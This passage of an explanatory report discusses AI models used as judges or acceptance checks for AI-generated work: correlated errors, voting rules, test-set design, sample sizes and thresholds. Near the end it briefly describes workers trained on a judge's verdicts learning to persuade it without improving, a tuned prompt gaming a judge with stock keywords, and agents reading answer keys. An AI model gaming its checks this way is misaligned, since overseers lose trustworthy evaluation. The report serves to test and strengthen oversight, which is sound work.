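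The mixed pair found 21 more errors than two fresh reviews by Claude, which found 64 (42.7%). Much of that gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer in this test. On the 29 items with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. A weaker outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a lower F1 than Claude in a fresh session.

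The advantage also varied with the material. Given the same information, Claude had the higher F1 on code (40.7% against 29.8%) and GPT-5.4 on tutorials (40.7% against 24.5%). A team that mainly reviews code therefore has little reason to expect another developer's model to do better on its own, though that model may still find additional faults.

The data have serious weaknesses. Claude's three fresh runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the published figure for the mixed pair comes from one of the better combinations of runs. The program that matched findings to errors relied partly on Korean keywords, but Claude wrote 20 of its 30 first-run reviews in English, so the program may have undercounted Claude's findings. It could also count an error as found when a review named the right line without identifying the error. Song couldn't check Claude's records against its original output.

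Research on exam questions also suggests that models share errors. According to Song's summary, Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked randomly among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so better reviewers may check each other less well than their individual results suggest.

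### How many independent votes does a panel contain?

For a panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent votes is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

As the number of reviewers k grows, the effective number of independent votes approaches 1/ρ, so a panel with a correlation ρ of 0.4 can never be worth more than 2.5 independent votes. The formula comes from survey sampling, where people from the same household or town tend to give similar answers.

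*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The reference label was the majority choice of 100 people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied judges of chat answers, and *SynthAVE* (2026) studied judges of product data for online shops.

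| Study | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 (implied) | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Choosing models from different developers helped only slightly. Kohli found that errors had a correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60. *SynthAVE* reports a larger gap, 0.53 against 0.34, but its 21 judges appear to include the same models with different prompts, which would raise the same-developer figure. Asking Kohli's judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

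A panel may not beat its best member. Kohli's panel was right in 72.0% of cases and the best single judge in 71.8%. On three other tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Giving more weight to accurate judges hardly helped. In *SynthAVE*, however, the panel beat every individual judge. A team needs labelled examples to find out which judge is best, so a panel can be a sensible choice for a team that has none.

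Some of the correlation may reflect doubtful labels. People often disagree about whether one sentence follows from another, and nine models that reject the majority's reading may be reasonable. But the effective number was only 2.7 even on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli cautions that the correlation may differ in code review.

### What does each voting rule do?

The voting rule determines how a panel balances false acceptances against false rejections. Suppose five judges each accept 30% of bad work and reject 10% of good work. The table compares independent judges with judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.4. The calculation for the correlated judges assumes that all five give the same verdict in 40% of cases and judge independently in the rest.

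| Number of rejections needed to reject the work | Bad work accepted, independent | Good work rejected, independent | Bad work accepted, correlated | Good work rejected, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (acceptance must be unanimous) | 0.2% | 41.0% | 12.1% | 28.6% |
| Two (a minority can reject) | 3.1% | 8.1% | 13.8% | 8.9% |
| Three (majority) | 16.3% | 0.9% | 21.8% | 4.5% |
| Five (rejection must be unanimous) | 83.2% | 0.0% | 61.9% | 4.0% |

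Shared errors limit how far voting can reduce false acceptances. In this calculation, all five judges accept the same 12% of the bad work (40% of 30%), so no voting rule can bring the false acceptance rate below 12%. Requiring unanimous acceptance gets close to that minimum but rejects more than a quarter of the good work.

When bad work would do a lot of damage, it is usually better to reject any output that at least two of the five judges reject than to follow the majority. With correlated judges and 1,000 outputs, 75 of them bad, the two-judge rule accepts about ten bad outputs and rejects 82 good ones. A majority vote accepts 16 bad outputs and rejects 42 good ones, so the two-judge rule stops about six more bad outputs but causes 40 more unnecessary repairs.

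A majority vote accepts more bad work than a single judge does if each judge misses most of it. Five independent judges that each accept 75% of bad work will accept 90% of it by majority. Most judges of feedback on student programs were about that lenient, which helps explain why rejecting a comment when any four judges rejected it caught more bad comments than a majority vote did.

Reviewers can also use unanimity to decide which cases need human review. Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer for 319 of 1,000 items, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong in only about 0.02%. When the judges disagreed, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time. Sending disagreements to a person would catch many errors, but the unanimous verdicts still need spot checks.

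### A panel that agrees with people but misses the exceptions

*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, November 2026) compared a panel of current models directly with human judges. Each item was a pair of English sentences, one of them labeled acceptable. About 20 people had judged each of the 348 pairs. For 19 pairs (5.5%), at most half of them chose the sentence labeled acceptable. One such pair was "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from", on which the judges split evenly.

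Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna each voted on which sentence was more natural, and the majority decided. The researchers compared this panel with groups of one, three and five people, using the remaining people's votes as the reference.

| Judge | Agreement with the remaining people | Disputed labels found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three models | 94.9% | 11% | 0.16 |
| One person | 86.9% | 47% | 0.24 |
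| Three people | 91.9% | 46% | 0.33 |
| Five people | 93.4% | 44% | 0.37 |

The panel agreed with people more often than five people did, but it flagged only 1.7% of the pairs and found about two of the 19 disputed labels. It almost always accepted the existing label, which was usually right. Claude, one of the panel's members, found about four of the disputed labels on its own, so voting lost some of the ones it had found.

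When the models rated each sentence separately instead, they found 38% to 52% of the disputed labels but raised many more false alarms. Neither the panel nor any single model had a higher F1 score than one human judge. These comparisons are imprecise because there were only 19 disputed labels. In a larger French test, the panel found 39% of the disputed labels, while one person found 50%. A disputed label also isn't necessarily wrong, since dialects differ and some sentences are borderline.

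The models' false alarms also followed a pattern. Tang and Qu tested ten smaller language models on the pairs whose labels people supported. In the English and French tests combined, they were 18.9 points less accurate on pairs that Gemini's ratings had flagged than on the others. Gemini and the smaller models apparently shared preferences that people did not have, although only one of the ten, Gemma 2 9B, also comes from Google.

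Song's experiment is the closest software counterpart, but it combined two lists of errors rather than taking a vote. A majority vote of the 14 judges of feedback on student programs also accepted nearly everything. Neither experiment shows how a panel of current models would vote on a complete code change or a working web page.

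## How can an acceptance check be tested before it is relied on?

Before the clinic lets a reviewer decide which booking forms go live, its developers can measure the reviewer's error rates on forms they already know should pass or fail. A team can't take these rates from a published study, because they change with the worker model, the prompt and the kind of work.

### Building the test

1. Collect finished work by the worker model, both good and bad. Forms that patients or receptionists complained about are the best source of bad work, because their defects are real.
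2. Label each item. A script can submit a booking and look for it in the database, and people can judge what the script doesn't cover.
3. If there is too little bad work, plant defects in good forms, and keep each original as a good item.
4. Remove anything that gives the label away, such as file names, comments and links to bug reports.
5. Run the reviewer with the model, prompt and tools that it will have in daily use, and show it one item at a time.
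6. Report the detection rate and the true acceptance rate separately, and count abstentions on their own.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) presents a test of this kind for circuit designs written in Verilog, a hardware description language. Each of the 114 designs has a working and a faulty version. Pairing the versions exposes a reviewer that rejects designs merely because they are complicated, since it will reject both. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the faulty versions, but it rejected 58.8% of the working ones and judged both versions correctly for 40% of the designs.

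A reviewer that can open files must not be able to find the labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) lists reading the answer key among the failures that occurred in self-improving agent systems.

The labels also need checking. Mahmud started with 120 pairs and found six in which the "faulty" design was sound and had failed only because of how the simulation software handled timing. Those six pairs accounted for 59 of the 12 reviewers' 118 apparent misses. A team should recheck every apparent miss, along with some items on which the reviewer and the label agree. Rechecking only the disagreements would favour the reviewer, as it may have done in the study of impossible programming requests.

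Reading the reviewer's reasons for rejecting the bad items is also worthwhile. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of Mahmud's faulty designs but identified the actual defect in only 41%. The other rejections count as detections, but a worker model that followed their explanations would repair the wrong thing.

### Are planted defects as hard to find as real ones?

Planted bugs are probably not a good substitute for real ones when testing an acceptance check. Mahmud had 12 reviewers judge two faulty versions of each of 42 designs. One version had a real bug, written by a language model that was trying to produce a correct design, and the other had a planted bug, made by changing a single operator or value. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%), so a test with only planted bugs would have understated their miss rate by about a factor of three. They rejected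 the sound designs at nearly the same rate in both conditions, 22% and 21%.

Mahmud's explanation is that a planted bug changes one visible detail, whereas a real one sits in code that a model generated to look right. The comparison is well controlled because the design and the correct version stay the same. But the 504 judgments cover only 42 small designs, so the exact ratio is uncertain and may differ for web pages or large code changes.

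Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) report a much larger gap in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*. The best of their five code reviewers, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 of 0.847 on 100 changes with planted bugs but 0.066 on 50 real pull requests.

Most of that gap may have other causes. The real changes had a median of 117 lines, compared with five for the planted ones. A program extracted the reference labels from the changed lines, some of which may not have contained a bug. The real pull requests were bug fixes, and the paper doesn't say that the researchers reversed them. If they didn't, the models were reviewing fixes and lost marks for not flagging code that the fixes had already replaced.

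#### Making planted defects more realistic

Planted defects vary widely in realism. *BuggyMLE* (2026) plants bugs in machine-learning code and rates their realism from 1 to 5. Bugs rated 1 are open sabotage with an invented comment to justify it. Those rated 4 or 5 resemble honest mistakes, such as returning the order of the predictions when the task calls for their ranks.

The way a team asks for a defect also affects how realistic it is. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) notes that a model told to insert a bug may make a small edit that has little to do with how bugs normally arise. A model told to rewrite code can introduce a bug by accident, which is closer to what happens in development. The paper's own method learns from real bug fixes in reverse, and its results suggest that this produces more realistic bugs than either request.

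The developers could make faulty versions of the booking form by undoing old fixes, or by having the worker model rewrite the function that reserves a slot and keeping the versions that allow double bookings. They should include missing checks and buttons that do nothing, since reviewers often overlook these. They should also report the detection rate for each type of defect.

A planted bug may be easier to detect than a real one, even if it looks convincing. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 Python programmers tried to tell real bugs from synthetic ones and were right only 55% of the time. But they also saw the fix and the error log, so the study tested how real the bugs looked rather than whether a reviewer would find them. It is safest to report results for planted and real defects separately, and to rely on the results for real defects when there are enough of them.

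### How many items does the test need?

The number of bad items limits what a test can show about false acceptance. If 7.5% of the work is bad, a sample of 300 ordinary outputs contains only about 22 bad ones. A measured detection rate of 50% then has a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 22.5) ≈ 0.21

or 21 points either way. The reviewer might catch anywhere from 29% to 71% of the bad work. With 100 good and 100 bad items, the margin would be about 10 points for a detection rate of 50% and about six points for a true acceptance rate of 90%.

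A team may instead want to show that the false acceptance rate is below some limit f. If the true rate were f, the reviewer would reject all n bad items with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5%. If the limit is 5%, the test needs at least 59 bad items, and the reviewer must reject them all, since 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%. The table also shows how many items the test needs if the team allows one false acceptance.

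| False acceptance must be below | Bad items, no mistakes allowed | Bad items, one mistake allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The team has to choose the column before testing starts. If it begins with 59 items and extends the test only after a mistake, the reviewer gets a second chance that the calculation doesn't allow for.

Even a good reviewer can easily fail these tests. A reviewer that accepts 2% of bad work is well within the 5% limit, but it has only a 30% chance of rejecting all 59 items. With 93 items and one mistake allowed, its chance of passing rises to 44%. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that a reviewer exceeds the limit.

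Finding 59 bad items among ordinary outputs would mean labelling nearly 800 of them. Planting defects avoids that labelling, but the calculation assumes that the items are independent. Fifty-nine copies of one form with the same missing check would test the reviewer on only one defect. Mahmud kept only one pair per design for a similar reason.

If the test set has equal numbers of good and bad items, the team has to use the check's acceptance rate for each kind, and the usual proportion of bad work, to calculate what share of accepted work is good.

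### RAND's tool for testing judges

RAND, a US research organisation, has published free software that automates part of this work. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software uses a model to alter existing outputs. Some alterations should change the verdict, such as rewriting a good response so that it clearly breaks the rubric. Others shouldn't, such as adding blank lines, rewording the text, or changing its length but not its content. The software can also submit identical copies to check whether the verdict stays the same, and edit the record of an agent's run so that the run breaks or meets the rubric. People can accept, correct or discard each altered item before it goes to the judge.

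The researchers tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta. They used two sets of responses to dangerous requests, a set of student essays, and AgentHarm, a set of tasks that test whether agents carry out harmful requests. On AgentHarm, they replaced Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.5 because Sonnet's scores often contradicted its own reasoning.

No judge was reliable on every test. The AgentHarm results are the closest to an acceptance check:

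| Judge | Rubric-breaking runs caught (of 16) | Rubric-meeting runs accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 15 |

Claude missed five violations and the other judges missed two each, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude's true detection rate could be from 41% to 89%. Dev and colleagues call their results preliminary, and they used only 10 to 16 items for most tests.

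They also conclude that changes in formatting disturb judges more than changes in wording, but the essay results don't support this very well. The score for each test is the share of verdicts that match the expected one, so a judge that was already wrong about the original essay loses marks again on the altered version. When the judges received unaltered copies of the essays, they averaged 37.5%, about as low as on the three formatting tests (35% to 52.5%). The formatting may therefore have contributed little to the low scores. A team that uses the harness should compare a judge's verdict on each altered item with its verdict on the original.

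People had to correct 14 of the 16 runs that the software had edited to violate the rubric, partly because the editing model's safety restrictions interfered. Automatically planted defects are evidently not always real defects, so someone has to check them.

### What do research guidelines ask for?

The guidelines by Baltes and colleagues are meant for scientific studies, but most of their advice on model judges also suits a team's own test. Researchers must report the model version, settings and prompts. They must also discuss known biases, such as a preference for long answers, and how closely the judge's verdicts match those of human experts. If a model replaces human judgment, they must explain whether and how this is justified.

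People should help write the criteria, and experts should check a sample of the AI judge's verdicts. Researchers should repeat the runs, report how much the results vary, and compare commercial judges with an open model. Agreement between several models isn't enough to validate a judge, because the models may share the same mistakes.

The guidelines describe one way to produce sound human labels. Two or three experts judge a first batch together and write down the rules they used. They then label further batches separately, measure their agreement, discuss the differences and revise the rules. Once their agreement stays above 0.8 on Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) for two or three batches, one person can label the rest.

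Baltes and colleagues offer little guidance on sample size, noting that related fields commonly use 100 comparisons without justifying that number. If 7.5% of the work is bad, 100 ordinary outputs contain only seven or eight bad ones, far too few to measure a detection rate. Baltes and colleagues also ask for measures of agreement and validity in their guidelines. For an acceptance check, these measures should include the two error rates.

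### In what order should the checks run?

Programs should run first and check everything they can. A script that submits a booking and looks for it in the database takes little compute, applies the same test every time, and isn't affected by a comment that calls the code correct. If the booking is missing, the form can go back to the worker model without any AI review. Kumar and colleagues used the same order to grade their code reviewers. A program settled about 70% of the comparisons between review comments and known bugs, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged only the unclear ones.

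After the programs have run, the AI reviewer checks what they can't, such as whether the error messages make sense or whether the code matches its comments. The programs will already have removed many of the obvious failures, and the remaining bad work is probably harder to detect. The team should therefore measure the reviewer on bad work that passes the programs, because a detection rate from all bad work would be too high.

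People are the slowest and most expensive check, so they should handle the cases left undecided when the reviewer abstains or two reviewers disagree. Asking the same model again rarely helps. Mahmud asked each of three models for five answers per item. All five matched on 93% to 94% of the items, and a majority vote never improved accuracy. Mahmud suggests combining different models or settling disagreements by simulation, which for the booking form would mean trying the disputed feature.

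People should also check a random sample of the accepted work. A worker model or developer may dispute a wrong rejection, but a wrongly accepted form can go unnoticed until patients lose appointments. The sample has to be random because people who pick forms that look suspicious will miss the faulty ones that look correct.

Such a sample can also help estimate the detection rate in daily use. In the earlier example, the reviewer accepted 944 of 1,000 outputs and rejected 56, of which 19 were bad. Suppose people check all the rejected outputs and a random 200 of the accepted ones, and find that 12 of those 200 are bad. This suggests that about 57 of the 944 accepted outputs are bad, so the reviewer caught 19 of about 76, or 25%. Because the sample contains only 12 bad outputs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 39%.

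### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the clinic decides that a missed defect costs twenty times as much as a false alarm. If p is the probability that a form is bad, accepting it has an expected cost of 20 × p, and rejecting it has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − p). Rejection is cheaper when

20 × p > 1 − p, or p > 1/21 ≈ 4.8%

The clinic should therefore reject a form even if it is 95% likely to be good.

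This rule needs accurate probabilities, which reviewers often don't supply. In Mahmud's test, Gemma 4 31B reported full confidence in 224 of 228 verdicts but was right in only 79% of cases. Choosing the threshold from labelled items is safer. The table uses invented results for a reviewer that scores forms from 0 to 10, and applies them to 1,000 forms, 75 of them bad.

| Accept forms that score at least | Bad forms accepted | Good forms rejected | Total cost |
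|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36 (48%) | 37 (4%) | 36 × 20 + 37 = 757 |
| 7 | 18 (24%) | 111 (12%) | 18 × 20 + 111 = 471 |
| 9 | 6 (8%) | 296 (32%) | 6 × 20 + 296 = 416 |
| 10 | 3 (4%) | 555 (60%) | 3 × 20 + 555 = 615 |

A threshold of 9 costs the least, although it rejects almost a third of the good forms. Accepting everything would cost 1,500, and rejecting everything would cost 925. If only 2% of the forms were bad, a threshold of 7 would cost less than 9, because there would be fewer bad forms to miss and more good forms to reject by mistake.

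The choice between thresholds of 7 and 9 is also less certain than it appears in the table. If the 8% came from 100 bad items, the true rate could be as high as 15%, and at that rate a threshold of 9 would cost more than the 471 for a threshold of 7.

A reviewer with a lower false acceptance rate can still do more harm overall if it rejects too much sound work. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed none of Mahmud's 114 faulty designs but rejected 13.2% of the sound ones, while Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5% and rejected 1.8%. If 75 of 1,000 outputs were bad and a missed defect were twenty times as harmful as a false alarm, Gemini's mistakes would do as much harm as about 122 false alarms, and Claude's as much as about 69. Gemini would be the better choice only if a missed defect were more than about 40 times as harmful as a false alarm.

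The team should choose the threshold and adjust the prompt on one part of the labelled work, then measure the error rates on a part it hasn't used. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, researchers tuned a judge's prompt on 15 directories of code until the judge matched the human labels 80% of the time. With the same prompt, it matched them only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

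### When does the test have to be repeated?

An acceptance check needs a new test when the worker model changes, using bad work from the new model, because its mistakes may be harder to detect. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as both workers and judges on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions. The judges caught far fewer errors from more capable workers, while their acceptance of correct answers rose only slightly. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found the same pattern with newer judges on difficult mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors more easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. Neither experiment covers code, but the software tests Iyengar examined also accepted more of a stronger model's wrong programs.

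When the team changes the reviewer or prompt, it can reuse its labelled items and compare the old and new verdicts on each one. Even a small change to the prompt can affect accuracy. When Mahmud asked three models to give their reason before the verdict instead of after it, with no other new instruction, accuracy rose by eight points on average. Baltes and colleagues warn that a commercial model can also change while its name stays the same, so the team should rerun the test periodically even if it has changed nothing itself.

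The test is most urgent when the worker has been trained on the reviewer's verdicts, because it may have learned to persuade the reviewer without getting better at the task. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model this way on school mathematics. The judge went from accepting 65% of wrong answers to accepting 91%, while the share of correct answers stayed near 20%. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with small judges eventually earned very high scores from those judges, but a stronger judge not used in the training came to rate the models lower.

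Automatic changes to the worker's prompt can have the same effect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a program that tuned a worker's prompt by trial and error. The judge favoured certain keywords, and the tuned prompt made the worker begin every explanation with a stock passage full of them. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the passage added nothing of substance. After any such training or tuning, the team needs to test the check on new work from the changed worker, labelled by people or programs whose verdicts were not used in the training or tuning.
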